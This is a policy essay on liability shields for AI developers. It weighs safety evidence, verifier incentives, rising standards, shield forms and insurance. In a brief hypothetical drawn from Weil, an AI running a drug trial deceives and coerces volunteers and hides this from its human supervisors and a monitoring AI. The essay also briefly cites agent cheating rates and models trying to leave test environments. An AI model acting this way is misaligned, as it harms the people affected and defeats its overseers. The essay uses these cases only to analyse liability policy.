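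Nobody agrees on what to count for a chatbot. A developer knows how many conversations its model has had, but rarely learns when a patient has followed bad advice, so the number of reported cases depends heavily on how hard the developer looks for them.

Tying a shield to those reports would make matters worse. Suppose one developer's model causes 100 injuries a year and the developer reports 90 of them. Another developer's model causes 300 over the same amount of use, and that developer reports 30. If the shield requires fewer than 50 reported injuries a year, only the second developer qualifies, even though its model is more dangerous and its reporting is less honest. A developer can lower its reported injury rate by causing fewer injuries or by reporting a smaller share of them, and underreporting is usually cheaper. Experience rating gave employers the same incentive to underreport workplace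 injuries.

Aviation deals with this by rewarding reports. An American pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system has revealed many hazards, but NASA warns that its reports cannot show how common a problem is, because they are voluntary. An AI law could likewise let a developer keep its shield when it reports an incident and remove the shield when it hides one. The incident rate would need to come from somebody with no stake in the result, such as hospitals or insurers. Until it does, the rate should carry no legal weight in the developer's favour.

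### Audits and safety cases

An audit examines the developer as well as its model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which is the best that current practice achieves, auditors depend largely on what the company gives them. The next level requires more access to confidential information and a look at the whole company. The two highest are not yet feasible, and only the top level could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper also warns that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, so findings should expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

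An auditor might examine a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo relies on one to decide whether to release new software, and says it uses crash statistics only to check that process afterwards. Draft United Nations rules for automated vehicles, which could take effect in early 2027, would require one from every manufacturer.

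A safety case can combine evidence that no single score captures, but its conclusion can be less certain than any of the claims behind it. If it rests on five independent claims, each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 77 percent. The people who write it may also believe the conclusion before they start. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because those responsible assumed the Nimrod was safe given its long service record.

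Audits and safety cases are better evidence of how carefully a developer worked than of how safe its product is. That makes them most relevant to punitive damages, which depend on how bad the defendant's conduct was. A second-level audit that was still valid when the injury happened could reasonably support a bar on punitive damages, with an exception for anything the developer concealed. Today's audits should count only as evidence. A written safety case could also help the claimant, because it records the developer's assumptions and the claimant can try to show that one of them was false.

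### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof about software covers every case that meets its stated conditions, including rare ones. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. A computer checked each step. One set of proofs, for a RISC-V chip library, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

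Anyone with the software can rerun the proof check and get the same result, so a developer cannot pass by repeating it until it gets lucky. If the code changes, rerunning the check shows whether the proof still holds. No other evidence considered here does as well on these points.

However, the proofs for the RISC-V library do not cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once, and a fault in the chip could still cause a crash. More importantly, a developer has to state a property precisely in order to prove it, and nobody can yet write "never gives harmful medical advice" in a form that a computer could check. A developer could more easily prove something about the ordinary software around a model, for instance that an agent's payment system never sends more than $100 without the user's approval.

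A proof like that could safely support an affirmative defence against a claim that the payment system broke the limit. The defence would not add much, since a claimant who alleges something impossible should lose anyway, but it might end the case sooner. The defence should not affect a claim that the agent made 50 foolish payments of $99.

### Why no rate can rule out a catastrophe

All the rates discussed so far depend on repetition. Suppose a legislature wanted to be confident that a model had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that killed thousands of people. By the rule of three, that would require about 3,000 years of use without such a disaster. Even with 20 similar models in service, this would take 150 years, and developers replace their models within months.

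Conversations are not independent trials of a disaster, so counting them instead of years doesn't help. Miles have the same problem. Waymo's 271 million miles are good evidence about ordinary crashes, but not about what would happen if a faulty update or a hacker affected the whole fleet at once.

Testers can count near misses, such as successful attacks on safeguards or attempts by a model to leave its test environment. A rising count is surely a bad sign. But too few disasters have occurred to estimate how many near misses correspond to one, so a low count cannot establish that the risk is acceptable. A shield based on any of these measurements should not cover liability for catastrophic harm.

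The table ranks the measurements by the most protection that each could justify now.

| Measure | Data available | Main weakness | Legal weight it could bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Security properties of 123 software libraries | Covers only a precisely stated property, under stated conditions | Affirmative defence to a claim that the proved property failed |
| Driverless cars' injury crashes per mile | 271.3 million Waymo miles, with 82% fewer injury crashes | Too few miles for deaths; a good average can hide a particular fault | Rebuttable presumption for ordinary crashes in well-tested cities |
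| Error rate of one-task medical AI | Clinical trials with targets set in advance | Performance can fall in a new hospital | Rebuttable presumption if local results match the trial |
| Audit or safety case | Audits at the lowest of four assurance levels | Depends on the company's information and soon goes out of date | Evidence now; a bar on punitive damages after a deeper audit |
| Britain's "careful and competent" standard | Ten draft principles | No numerical pass mark and no record of use | Evidence, until fleet data confirm it |
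| Cheating by agents | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs across 20 models | Only 25 scenarios, and another tester's ranking differs | Evidence, more telling when the score is bad |
| Resistance to harmful requests | Attacks on 54 models | Attackers can try again and share what works | Evidence of the developer's precautions |
| False answers | Guessing rates from 4% to 59% among four leading models | Doesn't measure how often answers are false or harmful | Evidence if the claim concerns a similar question |
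| Dangerous capabilities | Developers' and outside tests in several risk areas | Measures what a model can do, not the harm it causes | Evidence of what the developer knew |
| Reported incidents per unit of use | Incomplete reports and mostly private usage figures | Rewards developers that hide incidents | None in the developer's favour |

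## Who should do the measuring, and how can the bar rise?

A developer that can choose and pay its own assessor has a reason to look for a lenient one. If a good result also blocked lawsuits, the developer would benefit from it even if it was wrong. An experiment with pollution auditors in India tested a way to reduce this conflict of interest.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the regulator. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, and could lose their certification for false reports, but the factories chose and paid them. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

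*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement over two years. The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 factories for the new system, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

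Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit, often just below it. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59 percent of factories broke the limit for particulates, but standard audits led to citations for only 7 percent. The new system made false reports of compliance 80 percent less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms.

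Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for them. The share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly. Better measurement seems to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result had serious consequences.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Gujarat's regulator made random assignment part of its rules in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

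### When the seller pays for the rating

Credit ratings are a precedent for private certificates with legal force. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, and many pension funds could buy only those securities. Sellers therefore needed high ratings even if buyers doubted the ratings were accurate.

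Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. The three largest credit rating agencies doubled their annual revenue from 2002 to 2007, to more than $6 billion, mostly by rating complex products, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. When mortgage defaults rose, the agencies downgraded huge numbers of securities at once, and a Senate panel called these downgrades "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis" (Insurance Journal, 2011). Standard & Poor's and Moody's later settled with the US government over inflated ratings (*Credit Rating Inflation*, 2025).

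The agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall, so the crisis does not prove that the source of payment caused the bad ratings. A better test comes from 1974, when S&P switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issued bonds, as Moody's already did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings had been lower than Moody's but rose to match them after the switch. They rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

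Higher ratings can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers improved at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors. This may be because paying clients share more information. An AI verifier also needs the developer's cooperation, but a law can require the developer to provide access regardless of who pays.

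### Who would check the AI verifiers?

California's new law and the federal FRONTIER bill both rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), but neither adopts the main features of the Gujarat reform.

| | Gujarat experiment | California's IVO law | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the verifier? | Researchers, at random | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | A central fund | The developer may | Not specified, but presumably the developer |
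| Does anyone repeat the work? | Yes, for 20% of readings | Not required | The government may order it |
| What could cost a verifier its status? | False reports | The state must write procedures covering dishonesty, conflicts of interest and incompetence | Lost independence, obsolete methods, or models that prove too risky |
| Can injured people sue the verifier? | Not part of the experiment | The law does not address this | Only for wilful misconduct |

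California forbids an IVO to accept payment that depends on its findings, according to the final text that GovBuddy reproduces. But an IVO that wants to be hired again has a reason to please its client. Under the companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors cannot seek or accept a job with a developer while auditing it. An earlier draft would have extended the ban for 12 months after the audit, which would have done more to stop an auditor from going easy on a future employer.

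Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects competition to improve the verifiers. He argues that developers will avoid IVOs known to be slow or incompetent, and that an IVO doing biased or shoddy work could lose its licence. But Gujarat's audit market had both competition and a threat of decertification before the experiment. Duflo and colleagues point out that auditors in such a market can profit from a reputation for leniency, and a liability shield would increase the demand for lenient verifiers.

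The US House bill does contain some useful safeguards. The IVO must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot hide a bad result. An IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be too risky, unless the IVO identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The government can also order a new assessment to check earlier findings, though the bill does not require random checks.

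The bill would give an IVO immunity except for wilful misconduct, and an IVO that followed its legal obligations and the government's guidance could not be guilty of that. Losing its licence would therefore be the main penalty for carelessness. The immunity would be a more serious problem if the IVO's certificate also blocked claims against the developer, because one careless assessment could then leave injured people with nobody to sue. A better rule would make the IVO liable for negligent work up to the limit of compulsory insurance. The insurance would not pay for a catastrophe, but the insurer would have a reason to inspect the IVO's methods.

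If a certificate is to have legal effect, a public body should choose the verifier and pay it from fees charged to developers. A government laboratory could repeat a random fifth of the tests. It would need a stored copy of the exact model version, because the developer might have changed the model since the first test. Assigning verifiers at random would be harder than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year, because few organisations can assess a frontier model. The public body might have to rotate them instead.

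The verifier should not set the pass mark either. The FRONTIER Act lets each IVO propose its own measurements for government approval. This may encourage better methods, but a developer seeking a shield could choose the IVO with the easiest test. The Business Software Alliance (2026) raised a related objection to California's law, which does not explain how a court should decide which standard applies to a particular system and injury. A shield needs one public standard for each kind of harm, no matter who runs the test.

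### Four ways to raise a standard

Neither the California law nor the FRONTIER bill sets a numerical safety standard that rises over time. An earlier California draft would have had a state commission write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly, but legislators removed both. The FRONTIER bill would require the government to review its rules for developers' safety frameworks every year, but would not require the rules to become stricter. Environmental and health regulators have more experience with standards that change.

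The simplest way to raise the bar is to publish a schedule. The European Union, for example, set an average carbon dioxide limit for new cars of 130 grams per kilometre, fully in force from 2015, and a limit of 95 grams from 2021. A schedule lets manufacturers plan, and they cannot delay the next, stricter limit by performing badly. New cars met the 2015 limit two years early in official tests, but much of the apparent improvement did not occur in real driving. The International Council on Clean Transportation found that the gap between official and real fuel consumption grew from about 9 percent in 2001 to 42 percent in 2015.

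A regulator can instead base the standard on what the best companies already do. The US Clean Air Act's rules on toxic air pollution require existing plants to do at least as well as the average of the best-performing 12 percent in their category. In a category of 50 plants, the EPA would average the results of the best six, and the others would usually have up to three years to catch up. The EPA estimates that US emissions of toxic air pollutants fell by 74 percent between 1990 and 2017, though cleaner vehicles and other rules contributed to the drop.

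The 12 percent rule proves that a standard is achievable, but it does not raise the standard continuously. The EPA must review each standard at least every eight years, but a federal appeals court held in 2013 that the agency need not recalculate the minimum in these reviews. The rule also works poorly for a small industry, since 12 percent of eight AI developers is less than one company. For categories with fewer than 30 plants, the Act uses the best five, but five companies would be more than half of an industry of eight.

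Japan's Top Runner programme, introduced in 1998, bases energy-efficiency targets on the best product on the market and the progress officials expect. Each manufacturer gets several years to meet the target on average across the products it sells, so it can still sell some less efficient ones. According to the Japanese government, refrigerators became 55 percent more efficient between 1998 and 2004, compared with the 30 percent it had expected. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of this would have happened anyway. The refrigerator test also underestimated electricity use in real homes, and Japan adopted a more realistic one in 2006.

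In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), Andrei Shleifer proposed comparing companies with their rivals. In his model, a regulator sets the price each company may charge at the average cost of other similar companies. A company that cuts its costs keeps the savings, because its own costs do not affect its price. If the companies are identical and do not collude, they all cut costs to the level that is best for society.

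A safety regulator could apply the same idea to harm. Suppose three developers' systems cause 2, 4 and 6 injuries per million uses. Each developer's limit would be the average of the other two developers' rates, giving limits of 5, 4 and 3. The first two developers would pass and the third would fail. If the second developer cut its rate to 3, its own limit would stay at 4, but its rivals' limits would fall. One drawback is that the safest developer gets the easiest limit.

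Medicare, the American health programme for older people, has used a similar method since 1983, when it began paying hospitals a fixed amount for each diagnosis. Hospitals sent patients home sooner, and researchers at RAND found no increase in deaths, but more patients went home in an unstable condition. An AI developer competing on one measured injury rate could likewise neglect harms that the rate doesn't count.

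| Method | Can a company's own success make its next target harder? | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Published schedule | No | Officials may guess the pace of progress badly |
| Average of the best 12% | Yes, if it is among the best | Too few developers |
| Best product on the market | Yes, for the leader | One company can determine everyone's target |
| Average of rivals | No | Systems differ, and rivals may collude |

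### How companies can defeat a rising bar

A company may hold back improvements if doing well this year makes next year's target harder. Martin Weitzman analysed this problem in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). Suppose a company earns a bonus *b* for each unit by which it beats its target, and a share *λ* of the excess goes into the next target. An extra unit earns *b* now but reduces later bonuses. At an interest rate of *r* per period, those losses are worth *bλ*/(*r* + *λ*) today, so the company's net gain is *br*/(*r* + *λ*).

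If half of any excess over the target is added to the next target and the interest rate is 10 percent, the company keeps only one-sixth of the bonus. A company that cares much less about the future, with an effective rate of 100 percent, keeps two-thirds and so has less reason to hold back. An AI developer racing for customers might therefore release an improvement immediately, while one with a comfortable lead might wait. Setting targets by a published schedule or a comparison with rivals avoids this problem.

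A leading developer may also want the bar to rise too far. If it alone has the data or computing power to reach a certain score, it could press for that score to protect its market share, leaving its rivals exposed to lawsuits. The regulator should therefore check that at least two unrelated developers can meet a proposed bar at a reasonable cost.

Rivals may also agree not to improve. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though they had the technology to do it. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, while Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. A standard based on comparing a few AI developers would be vulnerable to similar agreements, so the regulator should raise it at a minimum rate even if no developer improves.

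Finally, AI models can improve so quickly that a test stops being useful. When ARC Prize launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1 percent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard setup. None of the leading models could have met a 60 percent pass mark in March, but Astra would have met it with either setup in November. Safety may not improve as fast as reasoning, but a schedule fixed for five years could become irrelevant in the same way.

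When a test becomes too easy, a regulator can carry its standard over to a new test by running both on the same models. If models that barely pass the old test score 40 percent on the new one, 40 percent is the equivalent pass mark, and the regulator can decide separately whether to raise it. The regulator should run both tests before the best models reach the maximum score on the old one, because after that the old test can no longer distinguish them.

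The rule about which models need checking can also go out of date. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model by a threshold of computing power used in training, which officials may raise but not lower. King warns that better algorithms could let a developer reach the same capabilities with less computing power, so the rules might not cover a dangerous model.

The most practical method for AI would combine a schedule with regular measurements of the whole industry. The regulator could announce the next increase a year ahead, limit its size, and depart from the schedule only if independent tests showed that the planned bar was clearly too easy or impossible to meet. Developers would know roughly what to expect, and no single company could determine where the bar is set.

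### From certificate to lawsuit

Suppose a developer sells hospitals a system that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Suppose also that a law presumes the system's design is reasonably safe if it misses no more than 10 percent of melanomas in an independent test. The test also limits false alarms, so the system cannot pass by calling every mole a melanoma.

| Date | What happens | Does the presumption apply? |
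|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | Version 1 misses 8% and receives a certificate | Yes |
| June 2028 | The developer installs version 2 without a new test | No |
| August 2028 | Version 2 misses 8% and receives its own certificate | Yes, for results from then on |
| January 2029 | The regulator announces a 6% limit, starting in July | Yes, under the old limit |
| May 2029 | Version 2 wrongly clears Ana's melanoma | Yes |
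| September 2029 | Version 2 wrongly clears Ben's melanoma | No |
| 2031 | Ana and Ben sue | The court uses the limit in force when each got their result |

A statute should apply the bar in force when the system caused the harm. If it used the date of release, as Texas does for cars, the developer would also have the presumption against Ben and would have little reason to improve version 2. If it used the date of the trial, the developer would lose the presumption against Ana because of a limit that did not exist when she was harmed. Under the date-of-harm rule, Ben still has to prove his ordinary claim, because a system that misses the higher bar is not necessarily defective.

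The six months' notice before July gives the developer time to improve the system and test it again. The right period depends on how long it takes to test a system properly. A medical trial may need a year or more, so nobody could comply with a new limit every few months. Developers can test a chatbot much faster, but they also change it more often. A certificate for a general-purpose model might reasonably last no more than six months, the longest interval the FRONTIER Act allows between IVO reports.

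Updates that cannot affect the test result, such as a new colour for a button, should not need a new certificate. For other updates, the developer should have to show that the old result still applies or repeat the test. Urgent safety fixes need a separate rule, because a developer might otherwise delay a fix to keep its certificate. The developer could install the fix immediately and keep the presumption for 30 days while a verifier checked the new version, but the presumption would not cover any harm the fix caused.

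Protection should end early if new evidence undermines the certificate. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that finds its earlier approval is no longer valid must report this within seven days. A shield law could suspend the certificate on the date of that report. Protection should end sooner, as it does under Utah's cybersecurity law, for harm from a fault the developer knew about and had time to fix. Otherwise a developer could stay protected by not telling its verifier about the problem.

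A verifier may also lose its licence while its certificates are still in use. If its methods have merely become obsolete, the regulator could give developers a short period to repeat the test with another verifier. If a developer helped to falsify the result, the court should disregard the certificate, even for injuries that occurred before the verifier lost its licence.

### Copies that nobody can recall

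Expiry works differently for open-weight models, whose weights (numerical parameters) anyone can download. The developer can stop offering a model, but it cannot update or withdraw copies others already have. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing the weights can count as a substantial modification, which requires the developer to publish a new report.

Existing copies of a model are hard to reach, even with the bill's emergency orders. By default, an order suspending a model also covers modified versions of it and later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It probably would not bind someone who runs a downloaded copy and has no connection to the developer.

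The law should judge the developer by the bar in force when it released the weights, because the developer cannot improve the copies afterwards. The test should include attempts to remove the safeguards by further training, since some users will try this. The protection should still expire after a fixed period, perhaps two years. After that, an injured person could bring an ordinary negligence claim, and the court would ask whether releasing the model had been reasonable at the time. The fact that later models were safer would not automatically make the developer liable.

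A company that offers the downloaded model to customers, by contrast, can replace the model or shut it down, so it should have to meet the current bar to get any protection of its own. If it has changed the model, it should need a certificate for the changed version rather than relying on the original developer's.

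## Which forms of shield keep developers careful and pay the injured?

In the earlier example, a developer spends $25 million on care to reach level 2, and its system still causes $25 million in expected harm. If level 2 is the safety bar, the form of the shield determines who bears that harm. The developer can also stay outside the scheme, where injured people recover half their losses. It would then choose level 1, and its total cost would be an expected $35 million, so it will join only if the shield makes its total cost lower than that.

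The table compares five forms of shield. The shares that people recover under the presumption and the cap are invented.

| Form of shield | Developer's total cost | Loss left with the injured | Does the developer join? | What victims of a catastrophe could collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 35 | 25 | – | Whatever the developer can pay |
| Full immunity | 25 | 25 | Yes | Nothing |
| Rebuttable presumption; the injured recover a fifth | 30 | 20 | Yes | Whatever the developer can pay, if they overturn the presumption |
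| Damages cap with compulsory insurance; the injured recover three-tenths | 32.5 | 17.5 | Yes | Up to the cap |
| Bar on punitive damages only; the injured recover half | 37.5 | 12.5 | No | Whatever the developer can pay |
| No-fault fund with a levy equal to expected harm | 50 | 0 | No | Whatever the fund holds |

If the developer joins, all five shields lead to the same care and a total cost to society of 50, compared with 60 if it stays out. The shields differ in how they divide the 50 between the developer and the injured. The developer joins only if it pays less than 35, which leaves the injured to bear more than 15. The bar on punitive damages doesn't meet this condition, though a developer that expected to pay more than 2.5 in punitive damages at level 1 might accept it.

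Full compensation therefore requires either a compulsory levy or partial funding from someone other than the developer. If the legislature imposed the levy, the developer would pay 15 more than it does without a shield, and the injured would be 25 better off. Alternatively, the developer could pay a voluntary levy of just under 10 and taxpayers could add the other 15. This public subsidy for AI would be easier to defend for a diagnostic system that saves lives than for a shopping agent.

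A fund can also pass more of its money to victims than lawsuits do. Ball puts the share that reaches them at 50 percent for lawsuits and 85 percent for the vaccine programme. At those rates, if a developer pays 5 in damages under the presumption, the injured get about 2.5, compared with 4.25 if it pays 5 into a fund as efficient as the vaccine programme. A small voluntary levy could therefore be better for the injured than a presumption that costs the developer the same amount.

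### Which forms reward extra care?

Suppose again that a new technique cuts the cost of level 3 from 45 to 30. Moving up from level 2 then costs 5 and prevents 10 in harm. A developer with immunity saves nothing by moving, and one that pays for a fifth of the harm saves only 2. The developer would move on its own only if it had to pay for more than half the harm, but it won't join a scheme at level 2 that makes it pay for 40 percent or more. No voluntary shield with its bar at level 2 can both attract this developer and lead it to adopt the technique. The authority has to raise the bar to level 3, where the developer would accept the presumption at a cost of 33.

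The levy's effect depends on how the fund calculates it. If the levy is based on the expected harm of each developer's own system, the developer pays 50 at level 2 and 45 at level 3, so it moves up to level 3 without being required to. If every developer pays a flat 25, level 3 costs it 55 and it stays at level 2. Trout ranks national funds financed by a fixed tax, such as the American oil spill fund with its charge per barrel, as the worst form of insurance for moral hazard, and considers them reasonable only alongside strict regulation. Experience rating can correct a flat levy, but it tempts companies to hide injuries.

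A cap affects care differently, because it doesn't reduce damages for accidents that fall below it. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout argues that a high cap need not create moral hazard, since a company's assets already limit what it can pay. Suppose a developer with $2 billion causes $10 billion in harm. Without insurance, the victims collect at most $2 billion. If the law caps liability at $5 billion and makes the developer insure all of it, the victims collect $5 billion, and the developer has been paying premiums on that full amount.

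But the same cap would save $5 billion for a developer that could pay the full $10 billion. A cap therefore has to be well above what the developer could pay. For the largest technology companies, that may be more than insurers will cover. The simplest solution is to require insurance up to a certain amount without capping liability at that amount.

### Safeguards and what they repair

A safety score can miss dangers that the developer knows about. Suppose a model passes its test, but engineers warn that a new payment feature lets strangers empty customers' accounts, and the company releases the feature anyway. An exclusion for recklessness would let the customers sue as if there were no shield. But the exclusion would not make developers take ordinary precautions, because a company that was merely careless would keep its protection.

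Developers have more reason to take ordinary care if the shield covers only the harms that the test measures. In the earlier example, the untested precaution cost 5 and prevented 12 in harm. If injured people recover half of such losses, the precaution saves the developer 6 in damages, so it is still worth taking.

The penalty for falsifying test data has to be larger than the loss of the shield. A developer that spends only 10 on care and falsifies its results saves 15. If the verifier finds out and the developer loses the shield, it can expect to pay injured people 25, half of the expected harm of 50. Cheating therefore pays unless the chance of getting caught is above 60 percent. If the developer had to pay for the entire harm, a chance above 30 percent would deter it. The same penalty should apply to concealing bad results, and the developer should bear the burden of proof, which Michigan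 places on the injured person.

Some dangers appear only after the test. In October 2026 the Trump administration's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but Eastland reports that the task force did not say what would happen if they didn't. Under a shield, a developer could lose its protection for later injuries if it failed to report a new danger promptly or to fix it by a deadline. Reporting a danger should not count as admitting fault, or the company's lawyers would advise against looking for problems.

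Finally, the developer can keep a share of every loss, much as a driver pays the first part of an insurance claim. This gives it a reason to make cheap improvements between increases in the safety standard. With a one-fifth share, it would spend $1 to prevent $10 of harm, because it would save $2. Trout notes that even small shares can change behaviour more than their size suggests. The developer must not be able to insure its share at a flat price, since that would remove the incentive.

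These safeguards also make the shield less attractive. In the example, full immunity is worth 10 to the developer. If the developer expected the exclusions to cost more than that in damages and legal fees, it would decline the shield.

### Weil's case for charging developers for near misses

None of these forms makes a developer pay for a disaster that would bankrupt it. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making the developer pay earlier, when its system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

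In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people, and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI that monitors it. The drug badly injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 in harm, so ordinary damages would be $10 million.

If the jury also found that deploying this system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected loss would be $2 billion. Weil would add that amount in punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant. The developer would then have a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe, even though no court could collect $1 trillion from it afterwards.

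In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil wants developers to expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause. In the example, a $2 billion award achieves this only if every such deployment leads to a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the award would have to be $20 billion, which could itself bankrupt the developer. The proposal works best when near misses are common and easy to detect.

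Developers might also learn to prevent near misses but not catastrophes. For example, they could keep AI systems away from clinical trials while giving them more control over computer networks. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and would base the award largely on how much the measures that prevent the smaller harm also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

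American law is another obstacle, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that they should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages. Weil's award is 200 times the ordinary damages. Weil argues that state courts could drop the recklessness requirement and that legislatures could also change the rules. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), also by Trout, objects that the awards might violate the constitutional right to due process and would send developers a very unclear signal about what to fix.

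A shield that blocked all punitive damages would rule out Weil's proposal to use them to charge developers for the risk of catastrophe. A legislature that wanted both the shield and Weil's proposal would have to distinguish those damages from damages that punish bad conduct, which a good audit could block.

### Would open-ended liability stop useful releases?

Supporters of a shield reply that liability without a clear limit would stop developers from releasing useful systems. Ball imagines a world where humans never evolved intelligence but could get it by drinking from a newly discovered spring. If the spring's owner were liable for everything people did with their intelligence, nobody would sell the water. Ball also points to the 1980s, when uncertainty about liability left aircraft makers, day-care centres and town governments unable to afford or even find insurance. Courts can award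 very different sums for similar injuries, and Ball fears that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China.

This uncertainty is a serious problem for Weil's punitive damages, because the award depends on the chance of catastrophe and no existing test can establish that figure. If the jury in the clinical trial case put the chance at 0.02 percent, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. At 2 percent, it would rise to $20 billion.

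Weil answers that regulators must make similar guesses when they decide how strict to be, and that they do so before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury can examine how the system failed. That is true, but a regulator can correct a rule before companies spend much on it, while a jury's mistake can cost one company billions. A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by setting the payment for certain kinds of near miss in advance. Weil also favours early legislation, because developers respond to the liability they expect.

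The objection that liability would keep useful products off the market is weaker. Weil argues that a developer made to pay for its system's risks would hold the system back only if the risks outweighed the benefits. This assumes the developer can charge for most of the benefits. When it can't, Weil proposes subsidizing it directly through grants, tax credits or prizes. A grant can go to a useful project, whereas a liability shield gives the most help to developers whose systems are likely to injure people.

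Broad strict liability could also leave customers worse off unless it made products sufficiently safer. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms* points out that many people already have insurance against injury. If developers must insure the same losses, customers pay for the cover twice, the second time through higher prices. Paying twice matters most for ordinary injuries, since few people have insurance that would cover them fully in a catastrophe.

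### When would insurers make developers safer?

Insurers could price some of these risks before an accident. Under the bills that rely on independent verification organizations, a verifier that misses a danger might lose its licence, whereas an insurer that misses one would have to pay the claims. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, therefore prefers compulsory liability insurance to verifiers chosen by developers. But an insurer has no reason to inspect a developer that cannot be sued, so full immunity would remove this source of supervision, and a presumption would weaken it.

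Even with liability in place, insurance does not always reduce harm. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, found in the 2025 review that insurance had reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, but had sometimes increased small, frequent pollution. Insurers do little to prevent small losses because inspections cost too much, and they can wait for claims and then adjust their prices. A disaster might ruin them before they could adjust, so they have to study that risk beforehand.

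Trout concludes that a law requiring $100 million of cover from many AI companies would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could and the largest companies would buy policies from their own insurance subsidiaries, known as captives. Trout favors a law that would apply only to the few most advanced developers and require at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, including biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. It would forbid captives that insure only their parent company and require insurers to have strong finances.

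The market would probably not offer that much. Insurers told Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6 to 10 percent of the limit, so $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million. They would probably refuse to cover more than about $500 million. Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly if developers did not form one. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and would share the savings from fewer accidents. A specialist insurer that is not a mutual can also use engineers to assess risk. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases premiums partly on what it finds.

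Liability also has to be clear and preferably strict. An insurer can save money by preventing accidents or by helping its customers avoid blame for them, and Trout cites research that found cyber insurers hiring lawyers who buried damaging information. Under strict liability, a company gains much less by hiding evidence of carelessness. Under negligence, courts often judge a company by the usual practice in its industry. A single insurer for all the leading developers might therefore help the worst of them catch up but would have little reason to raise the industry's standard, so a public authority would still have to do that.

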